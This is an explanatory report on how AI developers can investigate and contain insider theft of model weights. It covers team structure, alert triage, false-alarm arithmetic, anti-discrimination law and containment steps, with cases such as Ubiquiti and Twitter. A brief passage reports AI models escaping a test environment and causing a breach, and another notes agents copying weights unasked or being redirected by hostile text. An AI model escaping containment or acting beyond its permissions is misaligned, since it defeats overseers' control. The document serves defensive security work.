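Gardner and colleagues have seen companies place these programmes under the chief risk officer, the chief lawyer, the head of security, the head of HR or the chief financial officer. They found that programmes had the fewest complications when they reported directly to the head of the organisation or that person's principal deputy. Programmes under IT tended to concentrate on tools and data, and those under HR on managing people. Some under investigations or law enforcement units had trouble with regulatory compliance. The researchers give no figures for how often each arrangement failed, so their observations are a reasonable starting point but do not prove that one structure works best.

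The security department is well placed to lead when a file may be leaving the network, because its staff work at night, can read the logs and can close an account themselves. But a theft may reveal that the department failed, which gives its head a reason to play down the loss or to blame one employee for a wider weakness.

A legal department is better able to keep the inquiry lawful and its findings usable in court. But it is slower in the first hour, and lawyers may focus on limiting the company's liability when finding out where the weights went is more urgent. If the same lawyer advises on a search and approves it, the search also loses an independent check.

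A risk department has less of its own work to defend, since it neither built the controls nor manages the suspect, and it is used to comparing different kinds of losses. But few risk managers can interpret a storage log or disable an account, so they depend on the people they are supposed to supervise.

A mixed arrangement is probably strongest for stolen weights. Security runs the response for the first few hours, under authority the company granted in advance. Legal takes charge of interviews, covert monitoring and contact with the police. The executive owner reports to the chief executive and can overrule either department. Risk can review how the case is handled without running it. The handover needs to be clear, because if two departments each believe the other is in charge, both may wait.

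### How a small developer covers the roles

A start-up with 30 employees may have valuable weights but no general counsel or security department. Gardner and colleagues think such a company can still have a formal programme if its managers have established whom to contact and that person knows what to do. CISA also wants its teams to be scalable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks*.

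At a start-up, three people could cover the essentials. A founder acts as executive owner and handles communications, an engineer reads the logs and controls access, and an outside employment lawyer advises on how to deal with the suspect. The start-up can hire a forensic firm to examine devices and to recover and preserve digital evidence. It should sign the contract before any incident, because negotiating terms and checking for conflicts of interest could take up the first day of the response. Gardner and colleagues also suggest that insurers and security providers may be able to help.

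Some roles should stay separate even in a very small company. The engineer who investigates should not also decide whether to dismiss the suspect, and no single administrator should be able to lock out everyone else. Two founders could each have the power to suspend the other's access, and an outside director could settle any dispute afterwards.

A small developer that keeps its weights on rented servers also needs to know in advance whom to call at the cloud provider at night, which logs the provider keeps and for how long. CISA's *Insider Threat 101* (2024) makes writing the incident response plan one of the team's tasks. At a small company, the plan could be two pages of names, phone numbers and decisions, with a printed copy in case the suspect controls the network.

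### When the thief is on the team

Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at the American networking equipment maker Ubiquiti, helped investigate a theft he had committed. According to federal prosecutors, in December 2020 he used his administrator credentials to copy gigabytes of confidential data from the company's cloud accounts. He also set some logs to last only a day. He used a service to hide his internet address, but a brief internet outage at his home exposed it.

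Ubiquiti put Sharp on the team assessing and repairing the damage. In January 2021, while on that team, he sent the company an anonymous ransom demand for 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. Ubiquiti did not pay. After the FBI searched his home in March, he posed as a whistleblower and gave reporters a false account of the incident. The company's shares fell about 20%, wiping out more than $4 billion of its market value. Sharp pleaded guilty in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

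Ubiquiti's choice was understandable, because the people who know a system best can repair it fastest. But they often also have enough access to steal from it. An AI developer faces the same problem with the research engineer on its response team, who may be one of the few people able to identify a stolen file because they had permission to open it.

The company should first compare the team's members with the list of accounts that could have reached the missing files. Anyone on both lists should stay out of the case until investigators have checked their activity. If that excludes everyone with the right knowledge, the company can bring in an outside specialist, or it can pair an engineer with an observer from another department and let the engineer see only the files in question.

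Logs also need protection from the people whose work they record. A developer can send copies to storage that its ordinary administrators cannot alter, and require a second person's approval to shorten how long the copies are kept. With these controls, changing the settings on the original system would not have given Sharp access to the copies.

Gardner and colleagues warn that investigators may also abuse their powers by making false accusations, concealing wrongdoing by themselves or their colleagues, or using monitoring tools to judge someone's general performance. A company can reduce this risk by logging every search investigators make and having someone outside security, such as an internal auditor, review a sample. The reviewer should also check dropped cases, because a dishonest investigator could protect a friend by closing an inquiry early.

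The team also needs private ways to communicate. System administrators and assistants can sometimes read colleagues' email, and one of them may be the suspect or the suspect's friend. Gardner and colleagues recommend encrypting messages and arranging an alternative channel for when an insider may be able to monitor the normal one. If the company's AI assistants can search internal documents, the team also has to block their access to the case file.

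These precautions slow the work down, especially at night. The investigator on duty may have to suspend an account before anyone has checked for conflicts of interest. That is acceptable if the suspension is temporary and someone without a conflict reviews it in the morning.

### When the suspect is senior

Anyone with a conflict of interest should recuse themselves, meaning step aside from the case. This includes anyone who reports to the suspect, manages them, has a close personal relationship with them or could lose their own job over the inquiry's findings. The head of security may be at risk of losing their job if the theft exposes a control that the security department had neglected.

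Asking a conflicted executive to step aside means telling them about the case, which may warn the suspect. The investigator who receives the alert therefore needs written permission to bypass the normal reporting chain. If the suspect is the executive owner, the case goes to the chief executive. If the suspect is the general counsel, an outside law firm takes over the legal work and reports to someone the general counsel does not manage.

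A chief executive under suspicion should have no control over the inquiry, its budget or the careers of the people running it. The chair of the board or a committee of independent directors would take charge, with their own lawyers. This is harder at a start-up whose founders control the board. Its investors can ask for an independent director with the power to take charge of such an inquiry when they negotiate their investment, since they will have little leverage during a case.

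Anthropic recommends protection against insiders with the greatest possible access. This would also require an investigator who can act on an alert about the chief executive without the chief executive's approval.

### What AI developers have disclosed

Developers have published little about their own response teams. In 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider risk investigator to analyse unusual activity and work with other departments to reduce risk. The advertisement suggests that OpenAI expected several departments to be involved, but it describes a planned role and is poor evidence of how the company divides authority in a real case.

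Anthropic plans to use AI to search development logs. These searches would produce alerts, but a person would still have to decide whether to suspend a colleague because of one.

Court papers confirm that Google has internal investigators who question suspects. But the public accounts do not identify who at Google let Ding keep his access after the interview, or who at OpenAI chose to leave Alfozan in the office after the search of his bag.

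## Deciding whether an alert justifies a case

An alert is any sign of a possible theft, such as an unusual file transfer or a colleague's report. An investigator first assesses the alert, a step called triage, and decides whether to drop it, keep watching or open a case. Most alerts have innocent explanations, so a developer that opened a case for every alert would investigate many honest employees for each thief.

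### Where alerts come from

Access logs can trigger an alert when an account reads a weight file for the first time or reads far more of it than usual. Outgoing traffic can also trigger one. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold the company's weights, and security systems that can block unusual traffic. If a limit held traffic to ten megabits per second, a one-terabyte file would take more than nine days to leave, which would give investigators time to look into the transfer.

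Other alerts come from people, as when OpenAI's staff found the recorder behind the television. ASIS International's *The Usual Suspects* analyses all 102 successful US prosecutions for trade secret theft from 1996 to 2014. Most of the records did not disclose how the theft was discovered. In the rest, monitoring of computer use often revealed it, but colleagues and rivals reported some thefts too. A Boeing employee noticed Lockheed Martin documents at the workstation of a colleague who used to work at Lockheed. Visa called the FBI after a bartender at MasterCard's headquarters offered to sell it stolen papers.

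AI companies also train staff to notice outsiders seeking secrets. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes one OpenAI scenario in which a friendly parent at a playground turns out to be a spy.

Anonymous tips need extra care, because investigators can't question the sender, who may hold a grudge. Franklin Tao, a chemical engineering professor, says in a lawsuit that the University of Kansas reacted to an anonymous accusation of espionage by notifying the Justice Department and building a case against him. A court convicted him of a crime, but an appeals court acquitted him, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Kansas professor falsely accused of espionage wants university to pay for firing* (2026). The university had not responded to the lawsuit by August 2026.

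### What to check before suspecting anyone

An investigator can often settle an alert by checking whether someone authorised the transfer. A backup or a move between data centres should have a ticket, a scheduled job or a colleague's approval. A large copy without a second person's approval is much more suspicious at a company that enforces two-party authorisation, which Anthropic lists among its security measures.

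If nobody approved the transfer, the investigator needs to find out who was using the account. A login from an unfamiliar device while the owner's badge was in another building suggests a stolen password. The investigator can compare login and badge records without contacting the owner.

An AI agent may also have made the copy. Engineers at AI companies give tasks to agents, programs that carry out multi-step work on their own, and the access log may show only the engineer's name. The agent's record of its instructions and actions can show whether the engineer asked for the copy, or whether the agent made it while doing another task or was redirected by hostile text it had read. OpenAI traced a July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to OpenAI models that had escaped a restricted test environment, according to Freedom Bunker's *OpenAI Says Employee Planted “Sophisticated”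 Recording Device In Office* (2026). If the agent made the copy without being told to, the engineer is not a thief, but the company still has to stop the copy.

The investigator also has to check whether the account could access any weights. If it had neither standing nor temporary access, a large upload is more likely to be something else, such as a dataset. Old checkpoints and test copies may be kept outside the main store, so the check should cover every known copy.

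### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a developer has 2,000 staff, one of whom is a thief each year. Its detector catches 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else over the year. On average, it will flag about 20 innocent people and 0.9 thieves, so a flagged person has roughly a 4% chance of being guilty. People often mistake the 90% for this chance, an error known as the base-rate fallacy.

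A second sign helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose 60% of thieves show it but only 3% of innocent people do, so a thief is 20 times as likely to show it. On average, 0.6 of the 20 innocent people flagged and 0.54 of the 0.9 thieves flagged will also show the second sign. The chance that someone with both signs is a thief is then 0.54 out of 1.14, or about 47%. A third independent sign of the same strength would raise it to about 95%.

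Two signs are independent if innocent people who show one are no more likely than other innocent people to show the other, and the same is true among thieves. Real signs are often not independent. For example, an engineer preparing a model for release may copy weight files and work past midnight for the same reason. If 30% of the innocent people already flagged also work late, six of them will show both signs, and the chance that someone who shows both is guilty is only about 8%. Alerts from two tools about the same transfer count as only one sign.

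Investigators can sometimes get new evidence by sending staff a message that a thief might react to differently from everyone else. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded work on such messages, which have the drawback of also warning the thief. For example, if a message hints that certain file searches may attract notice, a thief may stop searching, while someone who needs those files for work has little reason to stop.

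Fake weight files, which Anthropic has planned to plant as bait, work in a similar way. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026), a mathematical study of such decoys, found that waiting until someone has touched several of them does not always reduce false alarms. To keep catching 99% of thieves under the stricter rule, a company has to plant more decoys or watch for longer, which gives innocent people more chances to stumble on them. In one configuration, a rule with three stages of evidence was more than 99.99% likely to flag a harmless employee.

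### What studies of detectors have found

*elicit* (Maloof and Stephens, 2007) tested a detection system on 284 days of traffic from a working company's network. The system had 76 detectors for behaviour such as printing on a distant floor or searching for the word "proprietary". A separate team played thieves, following scenarios based on real cases. The system caught them on 16 of the 19 days they were active and wrongly flagged an average of 23 of 1,548 users a day, or 1.5%. Over 250 working days, that rate would produce about 5,750 false flags, though some people would be flagged more than once.

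Administrative staff made up 10% of the users but 39% of the false alarms, so they were nearly six times as likely as other staff to trigger one. Their ordinary work involved a lot of activity across departments, which can set off several detectors at once. The system also missed both days of a scenario in which the thief took software from an internal store, because its detectors focused on documents. A developer could make the same mistake by monitoring its documents more closely than its weights.

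*Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes a harder test that the American research organisation MITRE ran in 2021. MITRE asked 150 employees to find sensitive information on a live company network and send it out. Some were given a legitimate reason, while others were told to imagine sending it to a competitor. MITRE found that anomaly detection and standard data loss prevention tools did not help identify insider risk, although certain combinations of behaviour looked useful. The paper's summary gives no error rates. This test resembles weight theft more closely than the earlier one, because the thief may be an engineer who handles the same files every day for good reasons.

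Recent studies have tested AI models as detectors, mostly on invented data. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), two models had the same F1 score, which combines the share of threats a detector catches with the share of its accusations that are right. But in the initial screening, one wrongly flagged 2.1% of ordinary behaviour and the other 81.3%. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), two older models caught all four threats hidden among 381 ordinary logs, but the study reports a false alarm rate slightly above 10%, which would mean about 40 false alarms. Newer models may do better, but a developer should check the false alarm rate before relying on a detector's overall score.

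Requiring several kinds of evidence can reduce false alarms. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports that such a rule cut them from about 80 a day to about six on a widely used synthetic dataset. A stricter method produced fewer than one a day but caught almost nobody. Malicious activity made up 1.26% of the daily records in that dataset, far more than any developer should expect, so a smaller share of flags would be correct in real use.

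Studies of known thieves can suggest where to look. A review reported by Channel Insider found that more than half of those who stole intellectual property did so within a month of leaving, and that 75% took material they had permission to access. *The prince of insiders* found that such thieves may seem like charming star employees, which is a reason to be wary of HR checklists that emphasise conflict and resentment. Neither source gives a false alarm rate, because the researchers studied only thieves, not honest colleagues who behaved the same way.

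### A ladder of suspicion

A developer can agree in advance on how to respond to each level of evidence. The plan below uses the decision-makers already proposed for the response team, and its time limits are suggestions.

| Rung | Evidence | Steps permitted | Who approves | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | One unexplained sign | Check approvals, schedules and login records | Investigator on duty | After three working days |
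| Concern | No innocent explanation found, and the account could reach weights | Review the account's past transfers in existing logs | Senior investigator | After 14 days |
| Case | Two independent signs, or proof that weights left without approval | Set a scope, preserve records, request covert monitoring | Head of insider investigations; general counsel for monitoring | After 30 days without new evidence |
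| Strong suspicion | Evidence that ties a particular person to the transfer | Interview the suspect; report to the police | Employment lawyer for the interview; general counsel for the police | Review every 30 days |
| Finding | Clear evidence, tested against the employee's account | Discipline or dismissal | Head of HR | Reopen if new evidence appears |

When a stage of an investigation expires, the investigator stops the steps it allowed and records why. Without a deadline, an unexplained alert could keep someone under watch for years. But deleting the alert immediately would help a patient thief who takes a few files a month. A reasonable compromise is to keep closed alerts for a year where managers can't see them, and to review them only if there is a new alert about the same account.

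In some countries, monitoring laws may rule out some of these steps. If the material looks like evidence of wrongdoing or danger, then before the inquiry escalates, a lawyer should consider whether the employee was preparing a protected disclosure.

### Quick protection on weak evidence

A serious threat can justify a protective step long before anyone has shown who is responsible. Suppose losing the weights would cost $200 million, about what Gemini Ultra reportedly cost to train, and suspending an innocent engineer for a day would cost $5,000 in lost work. If a suspension were certain to prevent a theft, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of theft was above 1 in 40,000, and a 4% chance is far above that.

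The calculation favors suspension so heavily that it could be used to justify suspending people over almost anything. It also leaves out the distress and distrust that repeated suspensions would cause. A developer should therefore reserve emergency suspensions for alerts in which weights are moving or could soon move, and restore access promptly if the alert proves false.

Severity does not justify punishment in the same way, because dismissal adds little protection once access has ended, and the size of a possible loss does not make an employee more likely to have caused it. In the example, dismissing everyone the detector flagged would remove one thief and about 20 innocent people. Even if dismissal required two independent signs, more than half of those dismissed would be innocent.

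The FBI made the opposite mistake with Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory whom it suspected of passing warhead secrets to China. According to the Attorney General's Review Team, which reviewed the investigation, the FBI first insisted that Lee keep his access so that he would not realise he was under investigation, and did not seriously explore ways to limit that access without alerting him. In August 1997 the FBI's director told the Department of Energy that it need not preserve Lee's access for the FBI's sake, but the department did nothing until December 1998. In 1997 Lee copied some of the country's most important nuclear secrets onto a tape.

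### How investigators chose the wrong suspects

The investigation of Lee had gone wrong before the FBI took it over. A panel of weapons experts had reached a limited conclusion about what China had obtained, but the Department of Energy misstated it to the FBI. *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, by the Attorney General's Review Team, says the department's inquiry should have identified several suspects but produced only Lee and his wife. Investigators dropped other people and places that could have been the source, and Lee's name was in the department's records on the matter months before the inquiry began. The FBI then opened a full investigation of the couple and did not question the inquiry's conclusions until December 1998.

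Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 felonies, and he spent nine months in solitary confinement. He pleaded guilty to one count of downloading sensitive material, and prosecutors never charged him with spying, according to Fox News' *Justice Department Releases Report on Wen Ho Lee Probe*. The review team found no evidence of racial bias, but The Nation's *Trulock Is Source of Botched Lee Case*, an opinion piece, cites sworn statements from intelligence officials who said the pursuit of Lee was racially motivated. Lee had copied secrets, and the FBI could have discovered this years earlier by searching his computer files, but it missed the copying even though it was fixated on him as a suspected spy.

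In 2012, Sherry Chen, a Chinese American scientist at the US National Weather Service, was investigated by her own department's security unit on suspicion of seeking secret information from a restricted database about dams. NextShark's *Chinese American scientist accused of spying for China wins $1.8 million settlement* reports that she had only meant to use an office-wide password to reach the database for work. Prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2015, but her employer fired her on the same grounds a year later.

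In 2018 a judge found the department had no cause to dismiss Chen and ordered her reinstatement, according to Resonate's *Wrongly arrested Chinese American scientist was a ‘victim of a gross injustice’* (2018). The department disbanded the security unit after a Senate report criticised it for operating outside the law. *Sherry Chen v. United States*, by the ACLU, which represented her, puts her 2022 settlement at about $1.8 million. Investigators might have answered the authorisation question at the start by asking how the office shared its password.

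Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, faced charges over emails to China that supposedly concerned a secret device called a pocket heater. The emails were about a different invention, his own, according to Techdirt's *Appeals Court Awards Half A Win To Professor Wrongfully Arrested*. Temple put him on leave, and the government later dropped the charges. Xi alleges that an FBI agent already knew what the emails were about. The Third Circuit (2023), a federal appeals court, rejected his claims against the agent but revived those against the government, without deciding whether the allegations were true. At a developer, the team's research engineer should check what a file contains before anyone accuses its sender.

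### Nationality and conduct

In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 employees to dismiss people or treat them worse in the terms of their employment because of national origin, even if origin was only one of several motivating factors. It can also forbid a neutral practice that harms one group more than others, unless the employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. According to Law and the Workplace's *EEOC Issues Enforcement Guidance on National Origin Discrimination* (2016), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission reads the law as covering perceived origin too, so being mistaken about someone's background is no defence.

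The law has a narrow exception for national security. It lets an employer dismiss or refuse to hire someone who has not met a security requirement that the government imposes on the job under a statute or presidential order. A company's own worry about spies is not such a requirement.

Citizenship is legally separate from national origin. The U.S. Code's *Aliens and Nationality* (2020) bars employers with more than three employees from hiring or dismissing people based on citizenship status. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents, but not most workers on temporary visas. An employer may treat people differently where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, which the Justice Department's *Understanding the Immigration and Nationality Act’s Anti-Discrimination Provision* says is rare. These laws address dismissal more directly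 than a secret review of someone's logs, but choosing whom to review by origin could still taint any later dismissal.

The security argument for considering foreign ties is that some governments can pressure their citizens abroad. *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (Axios, 2024) lists, among the threats to AI companies, employees whose authoritarian home countries force them to spy. Mint reports that several Trump administration officials consider employing Chinese nationals a vulnerability. An honest employee with relatives in such a country may have little choice but to comply, and a background check would not reveal a threat made after hiring.

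Nationality does little to identify a thief, even if people from some countries pose a higher risk. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 staff come from a country of concern, and each is three times as likely to steal as a colleague from elsewhere. More than 99.8% of the 400 would still be innocent in any year, and the other 1,600 people would commit 57% of the thefts. If the same detector flagged someone, the chance of guilt would be about 9% for a person in the group and 3% for anyone else. A second, independent sign from the person's conduct would change that chance much more than nationality does.

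The factor of three is invented for the example, and the ASIS study does not support it. The study found that citizenship did not distinguish offenders, and that 64.6% of the insiders were US citizens. These findings are not conclusive, because the study covers only successful prosecutions and does not include the share of honest staff who were citizens.

Investigators can also detect much of what makes foreign ties worrying by looking at conduct. NDTV reports that Alfozan was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who tried to recruit him for an AI venture, and that he used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. An investigator could treat those searches as suspicious regardless of Alfozan's nationality. A company can require all staff to report outside job offers and approaches from foreign officials, and follow up on undisclosed ones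 the same way for everyone. This would not catch someone who is secretly under pressure but has not yet acted.

A developer can also hide names and nationalities from whoever first assesses an alert. Maloof and Stephens similarly had an intermediary replace users' names with pseudonyms to protect privacy. An auditor can later check whether any group triggers far more false alarms than others, and whether the detector is reacting to that group's ordinary work. In Maloof and Stephens's study, administrative staff triggered far more false alarms than other users.

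## Cutting off access and preserving evidence

When an alert suggests that model weights may be leaving the company, the response team has to stop the loss, often before it knows who is responsible. This step, called containment, can range from blocking a transfer to closing an account. If the team has a suspect, it can watch the person quietly, narrow their access without explanation, or suspend them at once. The team also has to preserve evidence from the start, because careless containment can destroy it.

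### Watch, narrow or suspend

Quiet watching means leaving the suspect's access in place and recording what the account does. It can show where the files are going and who else is involved, but the theft may finish in the meantime. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the third revision of NIST's guide SP 800-61, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) advise weighing a quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker. Some defenders gather more evidence by redirecting an attacker to a sandbox, an isolated system they can monitor. Nelson and colleagues recommend consulting the legal department first, because the attacker may use the delay to gain more access. A team could swap the real weights for a decoy file, but an engineer who tried to run it would soon notice.

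Narrowing access means removing the most important permissions and leaving the rest. It works best when the change looks routine. For example, a company that grants only temporary access to weights, as Anthropic described doing in May 2025, can let a suspect's permission lapse and delay approving the next request.

Suspending an employee ends all their access at once. This gives the most protection, but it also alerts a guilty employee to the company's suspicions and is hard on an innocent one.

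| Response | What the company gains | What it risks | Facts that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch quietly | Evidence about motive, buyers and accomplices | A completed theft | The account can't reach weights, or a reliable block is already in place |
| Narrow access | Protection for the weights with less warning | An overlooked route; a suspect who guesses why | The suspicion is weak, or a copy has left and police are preparing a search |
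| Suspend | The most certain end to access | Flight, destroyed evidence, harm to an innocent person | Weights are moving, or the suspect has many ways to reach them |

### How long a transfer takes

Transfer time is the file size divided by the connection speed. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, so transferring it at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

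| Outgoing speed | 500 gigabytes | 1 terabyte | 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 7 minutes | 13 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 1.1 hours | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 11 hours | 22 hours | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 4.6 days | 9.3 days | 18.5 days |

A limit on outgoing traffic determines how long the team has to act. If an alert goes off when a tenth of a one-terabyte file has left, a limit of one gigabit per second gives the team two hours before the rest is gone. A limit of ten megabits per second gives it more than eight days, enough time to check the approvals, consult a lawyer and still stop most of the file from leaving.

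The limit has to apply to the total traffic leaving the weight store. If it applies to each connection separately, a thief with ten connections at ten megabits per second can take the terabyte in 22 hours. The limit also doesn't stop someone from copying the file to a portable drive, which could take 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second. RAND warns that a thief can still steal weights from a well-protected system if less secure copies exist elsewhere.

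Some experts RAND interviewed thought these limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. In May 2025, Anthropic called its own limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time until it would be very difficult to steal the weights without being detected first.

### Twitter and Ali Alzabarah

In 2015, Twitter confronted a suspected spy, Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who helped keep the site running. He was on a plane the next morning and has never stood trial. The case involved users' personal data, not model weights, but it is a well-documented example of what can happen when a company warns a suspect. In *Criminal Complaint*, a sworn statement from 2019, FBI agent Letitia Wu alleges that Alzabarah looked up the private data of more than 6,000 users for Saudi Arabia between May 21 and November 18, 2015.

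Alzabarah's job didn't require him to look at individual accounts, but he may have kept an old permission to use the tool that displayed them. He allegedly kept looking at accounts during approved leave in Saudi Arabia that summer.

Late in 2015, an FBI agent told Twitter's lawyers about an employee it was investigating and asked them not to alert him, according to the journalists Hope and Scheck (2020). The investigation was at an early stage. Hope and Scheck write that the lawyers distrusted the FBI and confronted the employee the following afternoon.

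Wu dates the confrontation to December 2. Alzabarah admitted looking at accounts without permission but said he had done it out of curiosity. Twitter put him on leave, took his work laptop and escorted him out of the building at about 4:29 p.m. That evening a friend drove him around while they tried to reach a Saudi official and the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles. The friend later testified that he heard Alzabarah tell the official, "I think they know and I need to leave," according to Courthouse News' *Defense calls feds' case against accused Saudi spy full of holes*.

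*Ex-Twitter Worker's Co-defendant Slipped FBI, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2022) reports that he evaded FBI surveillance and took an Uber to the airport. At about 7 a.m. on December 3, about 14 and a half hours after leaving the office, he boarded a flight with his wife and daughter. They changed planes in Los Angeles and left for Saudi Arabia at about 3 p.m. He resigned by email while in flight.

Twitter protected its users from further lookups, which could have endangered Saudi dissidents, but it could probably have done so without confronting Alzabarah. It could have removed the lookup tool from everyone whose job did not require it, and he would have lost access along with many colleagues. Wu says Twitter tightened access in this way after December 2015.

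### Why weights favour early containment

A team that watches a suspected thief for another day to learn about their contacts may lose the weights, and one complete copy is enough to do most of the damage. The company can't take back a copy, but it can restore an engineer's access if they turn out to be innocent. At Twitter, every lookup added to the harm, so stopping halfway would have protected the remaining users. Stopping a theft of weights halfway may prevent nearly all the harm, because part of a model usually won't run. Suspending an employee also keeps them out of the company's own logs, which hold much of the evidence.

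The counter-argument is that a warned suspect may wipe personal devices or flee. Alzabarah's flight shows how quickly someone with help can leave. A thief who expects to be arrested may also publish the weights or hurry to sell them, which could be even worse because thousands of people could then have copies.

This objection is strongest when a complete copy of the weights has left the company. Suspension then protects only the company's other models and secrets, and the best chance of recovering the copy may be a police search before the suspect knows about the inquiry. The objection is much weaker while the weights are still inside the company, because the suspect has no complete copy to release.

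The team should therefore first block all large transfers from the weight store, which stops the loss without singling anyone out. It can then check whether a complete copy has left. If one has, the team can quietly remove the suspect's access to other weights while the general counsel contacts the police, who may ask for a delay. If the theft is still in progress or the suspect has other routes to the weights, the team should suspend the person. If it can't tell what has left, it should at least remove the account's access to weights. It should never question someone and leave that access in place, as Google did with Ding.

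### The order of containment

Nelson and colleagues no longer give step-by-step procedures for handling incidents, because the details change too often and differ too much between organisations. The order below is for a full suspension and starts with the quickest routes to the weights. Several people can work through it at once. If a program is copying weights, they should stop it first.

1. Sessions and credentials. Changing a password may not log out someone who is already logged in. An administrator has to end every open session and cancel the tokens that keep apps connected, then disable the password, security keys and recovery options.
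2. Weight stores. Remove the person's permissions on every known copy, including old checkpoints and test copies. Cancel any download links they have created, since some work without a login.
3. Keys. Replace shared passwords and any access or encryption keys that the person could have copied, starting with those that open weight stores. A new encryption key does not protect a copy that the thief has already decrypted.
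4. Build and training systems. These often have their own permission to read weights, so someone who can change their code can make them copy a file. Block the person's changes and review recent ones. Anthropic requires extra reviews and digital signatures for some changes to sensitive code, which makes this check easier.
5. Badges. Disable the person's badge and tell the guards, because a colleague may let a familiar face in.
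6. Devices. Collect laptops, phones, security keys and drives. Lock any device that is out of reach, but do not erase it remotely without legal advice.
7. Cloud accounts. Check for administrator accounts that bypass the company's usual login. Nelson and colleagues suggest authorising cloud providers in advance to contain some incidents automatically. The company can't close an employee's personal cloud account, but its lawyers can ask the provider to preserve the contents.
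8. Scheduled jobs and AI agents. Programs that the person started may keep running with their own credentials after the account closes. List them, then pause those that can reach weights or send data out. Deleting them would destroy their instructions, which may be evidence. A thief could also have written a job that deletes logs or publishes files if they stop logging in.
9. Accomplices. Review whoever approved the suspect's requests for weights, shared credentials with them or sent data to the same destination. Google accepted Soroor Ghandali's assurances while, according to prosecutors, her sister was still uploading files. But a colleague who approved a request may have been deceived, and friendship alone does not justify suspension.

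Each measure needs an end date or a review date. Nelson and colleagues divide measures into emergency ones that must end within hours, temporary ones that last up to two weeks, and permanent ones. A block on all large transfers might last only a few hours before it disrupts training, while replacing a key is permanent.

After cutting off the suspect's access, someone should check that the suspect's old tokens and keys no longer work by trying to reach the weights with them from an isolated machine. The tester should record each attempt so that nobody later mistakes it for the suspect's.

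### Why a promise to delete proves little

An employee who promises to delete stolen files may be lying or may have forgotten a backup. Searching the employee's returned laptop may reveal that someone connected a portable drive or uploaded a large file, which is evidence that another copy existed. A search that finds nothing doesn't rule out other copies, because the files may have gone straight from a server to somewhere else.

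The evidence against Alzabarah was spread across several places. Wu says that Alzabarah's work laptop had connected to the networks of an alleged intermediary's company in Saudi Arabia. His Apple account contained notes about rewards and a permanent job, and the Saudi official's email account contained details about users whom Alzabarah had looked up. Investigators needed court approval to search these accounts. Twitter itself found no direct evidence that he had handed over data, according to the NZ Herald. If the allegations are true, this lack of evidence did not mean that the data was safe.

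Stolen weights are hard to trace. A company can search a device for exact copies of a file, but a thief can disguise a copy by compressing it, encrypting it or splitting it into pieces. The company should still demand the return of its devices and a signed list of every place where the employee stored files, so that investigators have places to search. But when it assesses the danger to the public, it should assume that a copy remains outside its control unless it can show that no complete copy ever left its systems.

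### Legal holds and logs

A company may need to issue a legal hold, its lawyers' instruction to keep relevant records, long before anyone sues. In the United States, the duty to preserve records generally begins when the company reasonably expects litigation. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal court can impose remedies if a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records and loses ones that it cannot replace. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records, the court may tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against it.

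When a company opens a case on a suspected theft of weights, its employment or litigation lawyer should issue a legal hold. The hold should cover access logs, emails, chats, badge records, camera footage, approvals and the instructions given to AI tools, as well as anything that might clear the employee. Because a notice to the whole research group would warn the suspect, the lawyer can first have a trusted administrator switch off automatic deletion in the relevant systems, and notify individual employees later.

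The administrator should first preserve the records that the company deletes soonest, often camera footage and detailed network logs. Logs also need a long normal retention period, because a hold cannot recover records already deleted. If Twitter had kept its logs for only 90 days, those available on December 2 would have gone back only to September 3 and missed June, when Alzabarah allegedly looked up about 5,726 of the more than 6,000 accounts. Text logs take up little space compared with model weights, so a developer can keep records of weight access for several years, where privacy law allows.

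Nelson and colleagues recommend constantly transferring logs to a small number of dedicated servers. Someone like Ubiquiti's Sharp should not be able to administer those servers.

### Forensic copies and chain of custody

A forensic copy of a drive includes all its readable data, even the remains of deleted files, while an ordinary copy includes only the files the computer lists. The examiner usually connects the drive through a write blocker, a device or program that prevents changes to the original. Speed matters with solid-state drives because they can permanently clear deleted data whenever they have power.

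The examiner then calculates a hash value for the original and for the copy. A hash value is a short string of characters computed from data, and changing even one bit of the data almost certainly changes the value. Matching values show that the copy is exact. If the copy still produces the same value a year later, nobody has altered it. The hash can't show who created a file or whether someone tampered with it before the first calculation. The team should store the value separately from the copy, because anyone who could change both could hide an alteration.

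Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14) lets a qualified person certify in writing that a copy of electronic data is authentic, often by comparing hash values, instead of testifying in court. The other side can still dispute what the data means.

Chain of custody is a record of who held each piece of evidence, when, and what they did with it. For a laptop, it might show that a guard collected it at 2:05 p.m., sealed it in a numbered bag and gave it to an examiner at 2:40, who copied its contents and locked it in a safe. Nelson and colleagues point out that organisations may not need formal procedures for every incident, since most malware cases never lead to a prosecution. A theft of weights might lead to one, and nobody can reliably reconstruct the record later, so the team should start it when they collect the first item. Nelson and colleagues also recommend recording what the investigators do,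 in a paper logbook if necessary, and restricting who can read those records.

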